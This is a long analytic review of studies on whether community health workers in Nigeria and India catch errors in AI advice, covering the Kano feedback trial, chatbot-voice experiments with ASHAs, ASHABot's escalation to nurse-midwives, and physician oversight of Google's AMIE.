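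Community health extension workers (CHEWs) were best at telling good recommendations from bad when these were advice to the patient, such as home care instructions. This fits their training, which focuses on outreach, prevention and basic care. The 11% figure is rough because it represents only about 12 of 103 recommendations. They did next best on prescriptions, possibly because CHEWs have handled many of the drugs and know what they are for.

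The workers had little reason to refuse a recommended test. Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how likely the disease is in that patient, and an unnecessary test looks harmless. The urine and blood tests cost about 50 cents, and in the trial nobody would carry out the worker's plan anyway. After the feedback, the workers added 27 tests for anaemia, which found one additional case, and 15 for urinary tract infection, which also found one.

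### Was the workers' selection better than following everything?

The table also suggests, on a crude count, that the CHEWs would have ended up closer to the physician's plan if they had followed every recommendation. The count scores each step towards the plan as +1 and each step away as −1. Following every recommendation would have gained 1.980 − 1.324, or about 0.66 steps per patient, while the CHEWs' own choices gained 0.739 − 0.444, or about 0.30.

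For prescriptions, following every recommendation would have gained 0.06 steps per patient, while the workers' selection gained 0.10. Their review therefore did better than either following everything or ignoring the model. For tests, following every recommendation would have lost 0.12 steps per patient and the workers' selection lost 0.04, so they would have done best by ignoring the model's test recommendations.

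These sums give a dangerous drug and a missing instruction to drink water the same weight, so they can't justify taking away the worker's discretion. They suggest that a clinic could give her more say over some kinds of advice than others. With this model, the clinic might have let her decide whether to follow advice about drugs but stopped showing her most suggestions for extra tests.

### Why hardly anyone reported an error

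After each patient, CHEWs answered a short survey that asked whether the feedback contained an error. They answered yes in 0.5% of encounters, or about three of 642. Yet in a survey at the end of their time in the study, 10 of 18 workers (56%) agreed that the tool sometimes made errors.

Abaluck and colleagues suggest that having to explain each error discouraged workers from reporting them. The explanation could be short, since the study's registered analysis plan (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025) words the instruction as "Please briefly describe the error." But even a brief description takes time when patients are waiting, and the worker has to put into words what a confident "senior physician" got wrong. A CHEW may feel that a drug is unsuitable and leave it out without being able to write down why.

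The two figures are less contradictory than they seem, because a worker who noticed an error with just one of her 25 to 40 patients could truthfully agree at the end that the tool made errors. Still, ten such workers would have noticed errors in at least ten encounters, so at least seven noticed errors went unreported. The planned question after each patient also asked about a "medical error", while the final survey asked about errors in general.

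However, a lack of error reports is weak evidence that the advice was sound. The workers ignored about 1,640 recommendations during the trial, more than 500 for every encounter in which they reported an error. A health ministry that monitored the tool through error reports would have thought it was nearly perfect. The ministry would learn more from the changes between the two plans, which the software can record without asking the worker to blame anyone.

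The workers' satisfaction was just as uninformative. In 95% of encounters, they said the feedback helped them provide better care, and 17 of 19 said at the end that they trusted the advice. But the physicians who saw the same patients mostly found no improvement.

### A removed test and a remaining drug

One CHEW responded to sound advice by making the wrong change to a patient's plan. She had ordered a rapid malaria test and planned to give a malaria drug. The model's recommendation was to "ensure the malaria RDT test is positive" before starting treatment. She then removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

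The patient did have malaria, so the drug would have been right by luck. But only about 3% of the patients in the malaria analysis tested positive, because the trial took place in the dry season. The same edit would have led most patients to take a drug they didn't need, while the real cause of their fever went untreated.

This is hard to classify as following or ignoring the advice. The worker responded to a correct recommendation by doing the opposite, perhaps because she misread it or clicked the wrong field. Measures of overreliance miss such mistakes because they cover only cases where the advice was wrong. A second automatic check, on the revised plan, might have caught this one, since software can easily detect a malaria drug without a malaria test. In the trial, the model gave feedback only once, on the first version of the plan.

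### How far the physician's plan can serve as the standard

The follow-rates treat the physician's plan as the right answer, and it sometimes wasn't. The researchers offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The results show how many of the people with each condition would have had a test under each plan:

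| Condition | Patients with a positive result | Tested under the CHEW's first plan | Under her revised plan | Under the physician's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The physicians missed six of the 15 malaria cases, while the community health extension workers (CHEWs) originally missed two. The CHEWs caught more cases by testing more than half of the patients. The physicians tested about a quarter and used tests more efficiently. But a recommendation to skip a malaria test counted as a step towards the physician's plan even if the physician had missed the patient's malaria.

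Physicians also prescribe what the clinic has and what the patient can afford. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) gives this as a reason not to treat agreement with the treating doctor as proof that a treatment is best.

Academic doctors judged the feedback more favourably than the physicians who had seen the patients. Three specialists in family and community medicine reviewed the notes of 59 patients, with two assessing each case. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. For the same 59 patients, the physicians reported a drop of less than 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

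Most of the disagreement seems to have been over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The prompt described hypertension as a low priority, to be addressed only alongside signs of severe heart disease. In the paper's sample reply, the model still put a reading of 163/107 first and advised the worker to start or adjust treatment if it stayed high. The academic doctors valued this sort of care more than the treating physicians did. The academics may have had a better grasp of long-term risk, or the physicians may have realised that a patient who came about a painful leg was unlikely to take blood pressure tablets for years.

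So some of the recommendations that moved a plan away from the physician's may have been good, and a CHEW who followed them may have judged well. The 59 cases can't be used to estimate how many, because the researchers selected them for having a first plan that the physician rated as very harmful or a large difference between the two plans. The academic doctors found serious errors in the physician's own care in only two of the 59 cases, which supports using that care as a rough standard.

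GPT-5's sorting adds more uncertainty. In slides from September 2025, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues reported a preliminary count of 2.83 recommended changes per patient, with 1.38 towards the physician's plan and 0.73 away from it. The final paper reports nearly a third more changes and a less favourable balance for the same patients and feedback. Language models can also differ considerably from people in judging health advice. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) found only weak correlations between human ratings of health chatbots' answers and ratings by older models, including GPT-4o.

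One result casts doubt on GPT-5's labels. According to those labels, the recommended prescription changes that workers followed brought their plans closer to the physician's on balance. But when two of the researchers grouped similar drugs and the team counted the mismatches, the revised plans contained slightly more drugs that the physician had not prescribed, and about as many omissions as before. GPT-5 may have rated the changes too favorably, or the workers may have made other changes that nobody recommended.

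Mislabelling would hide some of the workers' skill, but probably not much. Suppose GPT-5 mislabelled a fifth of the recommendations in each group, and its mistakes were unrelated to what the workers did. The true gap in follow-rates would then be about 6 points instead of 4. For the true gap to reach 20 points, about 40% of the labels in each group would have to be wrong, which is close to the 50% expected from random labelling.

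Abaluck and colleagues had planned to measure overreliance more directly than the follow-rates do. Under the 2025 analysis plan, the academic doctors would record any mistakes in the feedback and note whether following them made the worker's plan worse. The January 2026 paper does not report the results of that review.

The cases were also harder than those CHEWs usually treat alone. In 77% of them, the worker said that outside the study she would have referred the patient to a physician. CHEWs might filter advice better on familiar problems. But the slides describe these CHEWs as better trained than average, so workers in a rural public clinic might do worse.

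### What writing a plan first can and cannot show

The CHEW committed to a plan before seeing the feedback, so a drug that appears only in her second plan is probably there because of the feedback. The CHEWs produced a plan for every patient, which eases the concern that less-trained workers might have nothing to write down, although the physicians found that 43% of the plans lacked a diagnosis that needed treatment.

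All the workers wrote a plan before seeing the advice, so the trial can't show whether doing so made them better at filtering it. They followed 34% of the bad recommendations. Writing a plan first may have helped them reject bad advice, made no difference, or even led them to reject good advice that contradicted their plan. The first plan may also differ from ordinary unaided work. A worker may take less care if she knows that feedback is coming, or more if she knows that a physician will grade her.

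*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing 70 clinicians the opinion of a customised GPT-4 before or after they gave their own. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources, according to the team's summary of the trial. The three-point difference between the two orders is too small, in a trial of this size, to favour either. CHEWs also have far less training than these clinicians, so seeing the AI's opinion first might influence them more.

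The same trial revealed a drawback of letting the clinician go first, because her opinion can influence the model. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it came second, and in 3% when it came first. The researchers had told it to reason independently. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 versions of models from several companies and reports that clinicians' good and bad suggestions both influenced them.

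In Kano, the model received the CHEW's diagnosis and plan along with her findings. If she wrote "malaria" for a child with pneumonia, the model may have been more likely to comment on the malaria treatment than to question the diagnosis. A clinic could still have the worker save her plan first, but send the model only the symptoms and examination findings, then show her where its plan differs from hers.

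That would not solve the problem of missing findings. To test the effect of these gaps, Abaluck and colleagues combined the physician's description of each patient with the health worker's original plan and asked the model for new feedback. Its recommendations about tests improved: those that pointed towards the physician's plan rose from 0.37 to about 0.47 per patient, and those that pointed away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Recommendations about prescriptions and advice hardly changed. Some of the bad recommendations therefore arose because the worker had not asked a relevant question. She is poorly placed to catch these errors because she is missing the same information as the model.

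### Better answers without much filtering

A study in Lagos seems at first to contradict the one in Kano. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 CHEWs to answer 15 questions from women about pregnancy, newborn care, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. Each worker answered every question twice, once with their usual resources and once with ChatGPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Four clinicians scored the 1,080 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which had involved ChatGPT.

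The answers written with ChatGPT scored higher on every measure, and the CHEWs and nurses gained most. The CHEWs' median score rose from 3 to 4 for completeness, empathy, fit with the local context and overall preference, while the doctors' medians stayed at 4. But for accuracy and safety, the median was 4 in all three groups with or without ChatGPT, so the clearest gains were not in the qualities that matter most for catching errors. The assisted answers were also harder to read and 60% longer, which probably helped with completeness.

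The CHEWs were the least likely to say they had sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, their average agreement with that statement was 1.5, compared with 2.3 for nurses and 2.7 for doctors. They also found the questions harder than the doctors did. Moosa and colleagues did not record which of ChatGPT's answers were wrong or what the workers did with them, so the low score may mean that the CHEWs missed errors or that ChatGPT gave them few wrong answers.

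Large average gains don't require any filtering. Suppose that a model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with which questions the worker could answer herself. A worker who copies everything will get 85 right, however little she knows. A perfect reviewer would keep her own answer whenever it was right and the model's was wrong:

| Correct answers without the model | After copying everything | With perfect review |
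|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 85 | 88 |
| 50 of 100 | 85 | 92 or 93 |
| 80 of 100 | 85 | 97 |

The worker who starts with 20 correct answers gains 65 by copying the model, and perfect review would add only three more. The one who starts with 80 gains just five by copying but could gain another 12 by reviewing well. So the least-trained workers can benefit most from a model while contributing least as a check on it. Some patients also lose out, which the average doesn't show. If the worker who starts with 50 copies everything, she gives a wrong answer to seven or eight people she would have advised correctly on her own.

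## How ASHA workers in India responded to wrong chatbot answers

India's ASHAs have far less training than Nigeria's community health extension workers, so they are a harder test of whether less-trained workers can catch a chatbot's errors. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 in which 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan judged mock chatbot answers, about half of them wrong. The ASHAs said they would follow about 60% of the wrong answers, though the figure ranged from 7% to 100% depending on whose voice the answer used.

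The researchers wrote the chatbot's answers themselves and presented them as still images of WhatsApp chats. They did not use a language model because a live one might have worded its advice differently each time.

### The same advice in four voices

Each answer came from one of four imaginary chatbots. The neutral chatbot stated the advice plainly. The majority chatbot cited what most ASHAs in the area do, with an invented percentage. The peer chatbot told a short story about a fellow ASHA, who was sometimes named. The official chatbot used the formal language and emblem of the state health department. In a pilot, five other ASHAs all recognised whom each of the three non-neutral chatbots was meant to represent.

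Clear questions had one answer in the standard protocols, such as when to give a baby the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. Ambiguous questions also had an official answer, but local circumstances could make it hard to follow. In one of these, a mother wants to give birth in a hospital or clinic and her family resists. The right answer is to keep counselling the family. The wrong answer took four forms:

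| Voice | Wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Neutral | If the family does not agree, stop persuading them |
| Majority | 81% of ASHAs in your block accept the family's decision and stop counselling |
| Peer | An ASHA at your health centre stopped counselling when the family resisted |
| Official | Under health department guidelines, ASHAs should not insist if the family refuses |

Each ASHA judged four answers, two to clear questions and two to ambiguous ones, and said whether she would follow each. The questions came from the government's training material for ASHAs, so in principle the workers had learned the right answers.

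### How much wrong advice they followed

On clear questions, the ASHAs followed 84.7% of the chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its wrong ones (37 of 63). On ambiguous questions, they followed 61.7% of the wrong answers (37 of 60). Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that ambiguity weakened the workers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the pooled figures hardly support this, because the workers followed wrong answers at similar rates on both kinds of question.

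The differences between voices were much larger. The paper gives percentages, from which these counts follow:

| Voice | Clear: correct followed | Clear: wrong followed | Calibrated trust | Ambiguous: correct followed | Ambiguous: wrong followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) | 0.26 | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 0.32 |
| Majority | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 0.30 | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | −0.09 |
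| Peer | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 18 of 20 (90.0%) | −0.15 | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | −0.06 |
| Official | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 0.81 | 16 of 18 (88.9%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 0.82 |

On clear questions, workers followed 90.5% of the correct answers in the official voice and 9.1% of the wrong ones, which gives a calibrated trust score of about 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. In the peer voice, they followed 75% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones, for a score of −0.15. They probably didn't prefer wrong advice, since the score would have been just above zero if two more workers had accepted a correct answer. It is safer to conclude that they accepted most answers in the peer voice, whether correct or wrong.

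Ambiguity seems to have mattered most for the majority voice. On clear questions, workers filtered answers in that voice about as well as neutral ones, but on ambiguous questions they followed 12 of 15 wrong answers and only 10 of 14 correct ones.

The ASHAs got their best results with the official chatbot but disliked it. In a separate task, they compared the chatbots in pairs. They preferred the peer chatbot in 53 of its 61 comparisons and chose the official one 11 times. One worker complained that the official chatbot's long paragraphs felt as if "it was checking me instead of helping me". Another worker recalled entering 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100. When she asked her supervisor for help, he scolded her in front of 15 other ASHAs, and she stopped asking about her mistakes. She thought she would learn faster from a chatbot that told her about colleagues who had made similar ones.

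If a health ministry had picked the chatbot that ASHAs liked best, it would have picked the one whose errors they almost never rejected. But the ministry can't ignore their preferences, because a worker who dislikes using the official chatbot may take her questions to a general-purpose one that nobody has checked.

### Why the workers accepted or rejected an answer

Some workers accepted wrong answers on subjects they already knew. One said that when the peer chatbot was friendly and seemed to confirm something she did every day, it was "just a quick yes". Another worker also knew the right answer, but the official style made her slow down and compare, and she noticed the mistake.

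Other workers noticed that an answer conflicted with what they knew, but found a reason to dismiss the conflict. In one case, the peer chatbot wrongly advised that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. The worker had never heard of this rule. But according to the answer, another ASHA at her own health centre had given the same advice, so she thought it might be an update she had not been trained on. If she had acted on it, the child would have gone without protection against measles.

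Her reasoning was understandable, since health guidelines do change. Many ASHAs also told the researchers that they ask a colleague before a supervisor, who may be several kilometres away and harder to reach. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that this habit usually serves ASHAs well, because a colleague knows which steps a family will accept and which referrals will actually go through. The invented colleague in a chatbot's story gets the same trust, but doesn't have to live with the results of bad advice as a real colleague does.

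### Different voices, different claims

The official voice may have worked because ASHAs could check its claims, rather than because of its tone. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the advice as identical across the four voices, but the wrong answers made different factual claims. An ASHA can't check whether a colleague gave up on a stubborn family, and she may well know someone who did. The official voice presented its advice as a guideline, which she can compare with her training, where she learned that the department wants women to give birth in hospitals and clinics.

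Workers followed 35 of the 39 correct answers given in the official voice. If its formal tone had simply made them wary, they should have rejected more of these. They seem to have known enough to recognise almost all of the errors, but to have used that knowledge much less when the same mistakes came in another voice.

This suggests that a few weeks of training, plus years of practice, can be enough for ASHAs to catch an error in a subject they have studied, if something prompts them to compare the advice with what they learned. It is much less encouraging for subjects outside their training, where they would have no rule to compare the advice with. The published examples are all wrong statements. None leaves out a referral, and an answer that did might not contradict anything the workers had learned.

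Answers to the ambiguous questions are also hard to interpret, because a worker who follows a wrong answer may just be realistic. One ASHA said the official answer reminded her of her duty to encourage hospital births, but that some families are too aggressive to push. An ASHA who says she would stop counselling such a family may know the guideline well, so counting her answer as overreliance could mistake a practical judgement for a failure to spot an error.

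### How firm the result is

The workers followed two of the 25 wrong answers given in the official voice and 34 of the 36 given in the peer voice. Because these samples are small, the true share followed could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26% for the official voice and from 81% to 99% for the peer voice. These ranges are far apart, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

An uneven mix of questions could still explain part of the difference between voices. Each set had only five questions, and they were distributed similarly but not identically across the voices. If the wrong answers in the official voice happened to be for the easiest questions, the workers would have rejected more of them whatever the voice.

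The paper also reports identical regression results for clear and ambiguous questions when it compares the peer and official voices with the neutral one. The underlying answers differ, so one set of results was probably copied by mistake. The counts for ambiguous questions still show gaps between the voices that would rarely occur by chance.

The ASHAs' stated responses may differ from what they would do in practice. A researcher sat with each ASHA, asked whether she would follow the advice and had her explain why, which may have made her think harder than she would on a home visit. In a village, she might accept an answer faster, or she might ask the nearest colleague before acting on it. She could also ask a real chatbot follow-up questions, which the still images did not allow.

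Age, education and experience had no statistically significant effect on how much wrong advice the workers followed, but the study was too small to detect modest differences between groups. More experienced and better educated ASHAs tended to follow less of the wrong advice. One veteran was sure she would catch a wrong instruction on these topics even if it came from an auxiliary nurse-midwife. The participants had worked as ASHAs for almost 15 years on average, so the study provides little evidence about beginners, who have the most to learn from a chatbot.

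### Would an official voice keep working?

Each worker judged about one answer written in an official voice, so none had time to get used to it. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that with regular use, workers could stop pausing over formal language or come to see it as more legitimate. Either change would probably let more errors through.

If an ASHA uses an official-sounding chatbot for six months and almost everything it tells her about vaccines matches her training, she has less and less reason to check its answers against that training. If it then gives her a wrong rule she has never heard of, the department's name may make the rule more believable, since real updates come from the department. The worker who mistook the false measles rule for an update might have been even surer of it if it had come under the department's name. ASHAs who used ASHABot, a working chatbot, treated it as an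 authoritative source. Among the doctors in the chest X-ray experiment, however, the supposed source of wrong advice made no significant difference, so the effect of the apparent source clearly depends on the people and the task.

Developers also have to decide when a chatbot may use the department's name. If it labels only text taken from a real guideline, workers will learn that the label is reliable and may stop checking for the rare answer that applies the wrong guideline. If it labels every answer, it will sometimes attribute its own mistakes to the government. The peer voice has a similar problem. The researchers invented its stories and percentages and told participants so afterwards, but outside an experiment they would have to be true.

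Wadhwa and colleagues propose that a chatbot could use peer stories while a new worker is learning, then switch to an official voice that cites the guideline when she asks about doses or referrals. They also suggest combining the two, for example by following a story about a colleague who kept counselling a family with a note that the guidelines recommend this. They have not tested either idea. A combined answer might encourage workers to compare the advice with their training, or it might make a wrong answer seem both familiar and official.

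It may also be hard to restrict a friendly-sounding chatbot to training. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) described a study of 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan who tried a chatbot for practising difficult conversations with patients. Several wanted to ask it for clinical information or play its audio to family members. If they played the audio, the family would hear the advice before the ASHA had much chance to correct it.

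Wadhwa and colleagues concentrate on wrong advice that workers follow. They reason that an ASHA who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her colleagues. That is fair for a question about breastfeeding, but less reassuring when the correct answer was an urgent referral and her own first guess was to wait. In the experiment, the official voice did not force a trade-off between catching wrong answers and accepting correct ones, since workers accepted most of its correct answers. A voice that prompts more doubt about unfamiliar subjects might.

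### Beliefs about machines

ASHAs' trust in AI predates LLM chatbots. Okolo, Kamath and colleagues interviewed 21 ASHAs in Uttar Pradesh by telephone in 2020 for *It cannot do all of my work* (2021). They first sent the ASHAs a short video of an ASHA scanning a sick baby with a fictional phone app, which diagnosed pneumonia. None of the 21 knew what AI was, and some expected the app to diagnose other conditions too, including cancer.

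The ASHAs were told in the video that the app sometimes makes mistakes, but 17 of them said they would trust it to be correct. Six would follow it even if it contradicted their own diagnosis. Fifteen felt that their knowledge and training would tell them when it was wrong, and only one thought she might miss a mistake. Wadhwa and colleagues later found that ASHAs accepted roughly 60% of a tool's wrong answers. The workers and the tool were different, but this result gives little reason to rely on the first group's confidence that they would notice mistakes.

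Twelve of the ASHAs in the 2020 interviews planned to run the app two or three times if they doubted a result. Those who expected to recognise an error would repeat the test until the result matched their own judgement. Repeating the test helps if the first photograph was blurred, but a worker who is mistaken will stop as soon as the app gives the same wrong result. A worker who rephrases a question to a chatbot until she likes the answer would run the same risk.

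### Explanations that workers misread

One response to blind trust is to show how the AI reached its result. *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of this approach with 35 ASHAs in Uttar Pradesh. Each photographed a yellow-painted baby doll with a mock app, which displayed a prepared diagnosis of jaundice. The app then showed simplified versions of LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced a model's prediction.

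The workers mostly thought that the highlighted areas had jaundice and the others had less or none, although they knew that jaundice affects the whole body. Some thought that three images, which represented three possible diagnoses, showed one baby getting sicker. Only one of the 35 workers could make good use of the colour scale. When a later version stated the model's confidence as 95%, one worker thought the number was a body temperature in degrees Fahrenheit.

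The researchers removed the colours and added plain labels, which helped a few workers, but most still saw symptoms. Even so, the workers wanted explanations in the app, both to learn from them and to convince families that the diagnosis was not arbitrary.

Most of the workers already trusted the app, and Okolo and colleagues found that the explanations strengthened that trust despite the workers' misunderstandings. "A machine can never be wrong," one worker said, and several compared the app to a thermometer. When an explanation contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they doubted their own knowledge. Reviewers can't use an explanation to check an answer if they can't interpret it, whereas a doctor may at least be able to judge whether a chatbot's citation supports its answer.

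One worker reached a more useful conclusion by accident. The closest Hindi word for "prediction" also means "prophecy", so she understood that the app's predictions were uncertain and that a doctor would make the real diagnosis.

Researchers have since tried explanations that users can explore or question. *Explorable Explainable AI* (Solano-Kamaiko, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to improve Indian health workers' understanding of AI. Wadhwa and colleagues summarise this paper and the jaundice study as finding that workers valued AI output because it gave their advice legitimacy, even when they did not understand the explanations. Using AI output this way could make an error more persuasive to a family.

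*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (October 2026) compared a dashboard of explanations with an assistant that lets people ask about a model's predictions in ordinary language. It describes earlier evidence as mixed on whether explanations help people trust AI appropriately. Its participants were clinicians, medical and nursing students, and public health researchers, who can probably think of better questions than an ASHA who doesn't know what is missing. It also cites a study of 63 surgeons and physicians who trusted and accepted explanations more when the explanations suited clinicians. But users of the peer chatbot also trusted it more, and they rejected almost none of its errors.

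In their jaundice study, Okolo and colleagues suggest basing designs on what health workers already do when a rapid test is inconclusive, such as repeating the test, looking at the patient's symptoms or making a referral. They did not test such a design. A chatbot might follow this suggestion by listing the facts its advice depends on, in words the worker can check. For example, an answer recommending a malaria test for a feverish child could state that it applies only if he has not had convulsions. If his mother had just told the ASHA that he had, the ASHA could see that the advice did not fit him, even if she had never learned that convulsions require referral.

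## Passing uncertain questions to a better-trained person

If a chatbot lists the facts its advice depends on, the ASHA still has to check them. Developers have also tried having someone with more training do the checking remotely, by reading the question or the model's answer. This works only if the right questions reach that person and she has time for them. ASHABot, which ran on GPT-4 in 2024, had trouble with both.

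Ramjee and colleagues built ASHABot with Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit, and ASHAs use it in Hindi through WhatsApp. When an ASHA asks a question, the software searches documents that doctors have approved, mainly ASHA training manuals and government guidelines. GPT-4 then writes an answer from the passages this search finds. If the search finds nothing useful, ASHABot replies "I don't know" and sends the question to several auxiliary nurse-midwives (ANMs). Once at least three have given relevant answers, the model combines them into one, following the majority if they disagree, and sends it to the ASHA. If there is a tie, the software asks more ANMs.

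A doctor must approve the new information before it enters the collection. This protects ASHAs who ask the same question later, but the first ASHA to ask gets the ANMs' answer without a doctor's approval.

### Which answers nobody reviews

From March to May 2024, testers from the project asked ASHABot 374 questions, and Khushi Baby's field workers rated the replies:

| Reply | Questions | Sent to ANMs? |
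|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 273 | No |
| Accurate but incomplete | 17 | No |
| Inaccurate | 9 | No |
| "I don't know" | 75 | Yes |

The system sent a fifth of the questions to the people playing the ANMs, but it sent none of the 26 questions that had a flawed answer. ASHABot passes on a question only when it has no answer, so any wrong answer it gives goes straight to the ASHA.

Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses. The search had found a relevant passage, so the system didn't answer "I don't know". The team added doctor-verified answers and told the model to prioritize recent updates, but the team could make these fixes only because the testers had noticed the errors.

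The software had often misheard or mistranslated the 75 unanswered questions, for example by turning "ASHA" into "hope", which is what the word means in Hindi. Most of the questions had little to do with medical uncertainty, so the ANMs would spend much of their time on language problems. They would never see a wrong dose in the answer to a question the software had understood well.

There may also have been more than nine inaccurate answers, because the field workers who rated them were not clinicians. They judged 3% of the answers inaccurate. Two doctors who reviewed 63 and 100 of ASHABot's answers gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%, but these are only loosely comparable because the doctors used a different scale and different samples.

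### Few answers from the supervisors

In the field study, 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs used ASHABot for 107 days between May and August 2024. The ASHAs sent 1,612 clinical questions, and ASHABot replied "I don't know" to 264 of them. Only 19 of these received a consensus answer, after an average of 59 hours. By then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere.

The system prompted the ANMs 6,915 times, or 461 times each, and they sent 788 messages in reply, more than 40 for every consensus answer. But each question drew an average of only 2.3 responses when it needed at least three. The timing was also poor, since ASHAs sent 37% of their messages between 5 and 9 in the morning and no ANM replied after 5 in the afternoon.

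ANMs received no pay for this work, and some felt overwhelmed by the number of questions or thought many were too basic. Others feared blame. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said, and most ANMs ignored questions they couldn't answer rather than admit this on record. Some questions were impossible to answer safely, such as one about a dose that didn't specify whether the patient was the mother or the newborn, and the ANMs had no way to ask. But a few felt that combining several answers reduced their individual liability.

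Accepting a single ANM's reply would have produced many more answers, but with less protection against mistakes. If each ANM has a 90% chance of being right and they answer independently, the majority of three is right about 97% of the time. If each has a 40% chance and those who are wrong make the same mistake, the majority is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one. The answers also weren't always independent. Two neighbouring ANMs looked up answers together and replied from each other's phones, so one web search could count as two votes.

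ASHABot has since grown to 869 ASHAs, and nurses' answers now come back within hours, according to Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*. The long-term goal is to reach all one million ASHAs. At the rate in the field study, they would generate about 123,000 unanswered questions a day, requiring about 370,000 replies. IDR's *Can AI chatbots fix India's healthcare gap?*, an article in an Indian development magazine, puts the number of ANMs at more than 200,000. Each ANM would have to send almost two replies a day, nearly four times as many as ANMs sent in the study.

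Even a prompt reply from a supervisor may not be an improvement. One ASHA believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food, but ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her ANM, who agreed with her, although Ramjee and colleagues considered the chatbot's answer correct. In Rwanda, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) found that older models, including GPT-4o, scored higher than local clinicians on every measure when answering community health workers' questions. But those scores are averages over all questions, so the result may not hold for the ones a chatbot cannot answer, which are the ones ASHABot passes on.

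### How "I don't know" builds trust

Before the study, the field worker warned the ASHAs that ASHABot could be wrong and told them to consult their ANMs when unsure. At first, many tested it with questions they could already answer, or compared its answers with a handbook. It did well, so they gradually checked less. The "I don't know" replies increased their trust, because they concluded that ASHABot gave this reply whenever it lacked accurate information.

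This conclusion was natural but risky. An "I don't know" means the search found nothing useful, and it doesn't show that answers are right when the search does find something. If these replies lead ASHAs to check less, they weaken the only review a confident answer gets before it reaches a patient. Many ASHAs were also more inclined to believe ASHABot than their ANM when the two disagreed, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry.

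One ASHA accidentally gave two babies each other's vaccines in a crowded, chaotic session. She asked ASHABot, which told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month. "I was relaxed," she said, explaining that she would otherwise have visited both homes repeatedly. The advice may well have been sound. But because ASHABot answered the question itself, no ANM saw it, and the babies didn't get those extra visits. Project staff monitored the conversations and might have noticed a serious error afterwards.

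### A physician who approves every answer

Google's guardrailed AMIE, a research system that interviews patients by text chat, avoids this gap by withholding all individual advice until a physician approves it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The system asks about symptoms and medical history, but must not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend tests or treatment. A second AI agent screens each message and rewrites any that contains such advice.

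After the chat, the system writes a clinical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads both along with the transcript, makes any changes, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The test used 60 invented cases played by actors. In each case, the actor spoke to AMIE, to an early-career primary care physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician associate. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice, and they had no help from the AI. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and another group of physicians graded the results. This appears to be the Google experiment that Agweyu and colleagues cite in discussing the Kenyan records.

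| Result | Guardrailed AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician associates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the chat | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, according to an AI grader | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

The comparison probably favours the AI, because physicians normally give advice as they go and those in the study had not been trained to hold it back. Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Google's parent company, warn against treating the scores as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice.

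The physicians who oversaw AMIE accepted its message to the patient, sometimes after editing it, in 93% of cases. Their edits to the notes improved the diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. In 26 cases (43%), the graders judged that the physician had not edited the message appropriately. Many flaws therefore apparently survived review by doctors who had a median of 12 years' experience and could read the whole conversation.

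Some of the 43% may reflect disagreement between doctors rather than missed errors. The physicians often edited for brevity or billing, while the graders may have had other purposes in mind. The reviewers did consistently correct invented details, and they often added urgent referrals or important tests that the draft had left out.

However, a reviewer can't correct a note using information that nobody collected. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that the case writers had listed, while the two groups of clinicians asked about 40% and 52%. Good clinicians don't ask about every possible symptom, but if one of the 36% that AMIE didn't ask about mattered, the overseeing physician would have had to think of it unprompted.

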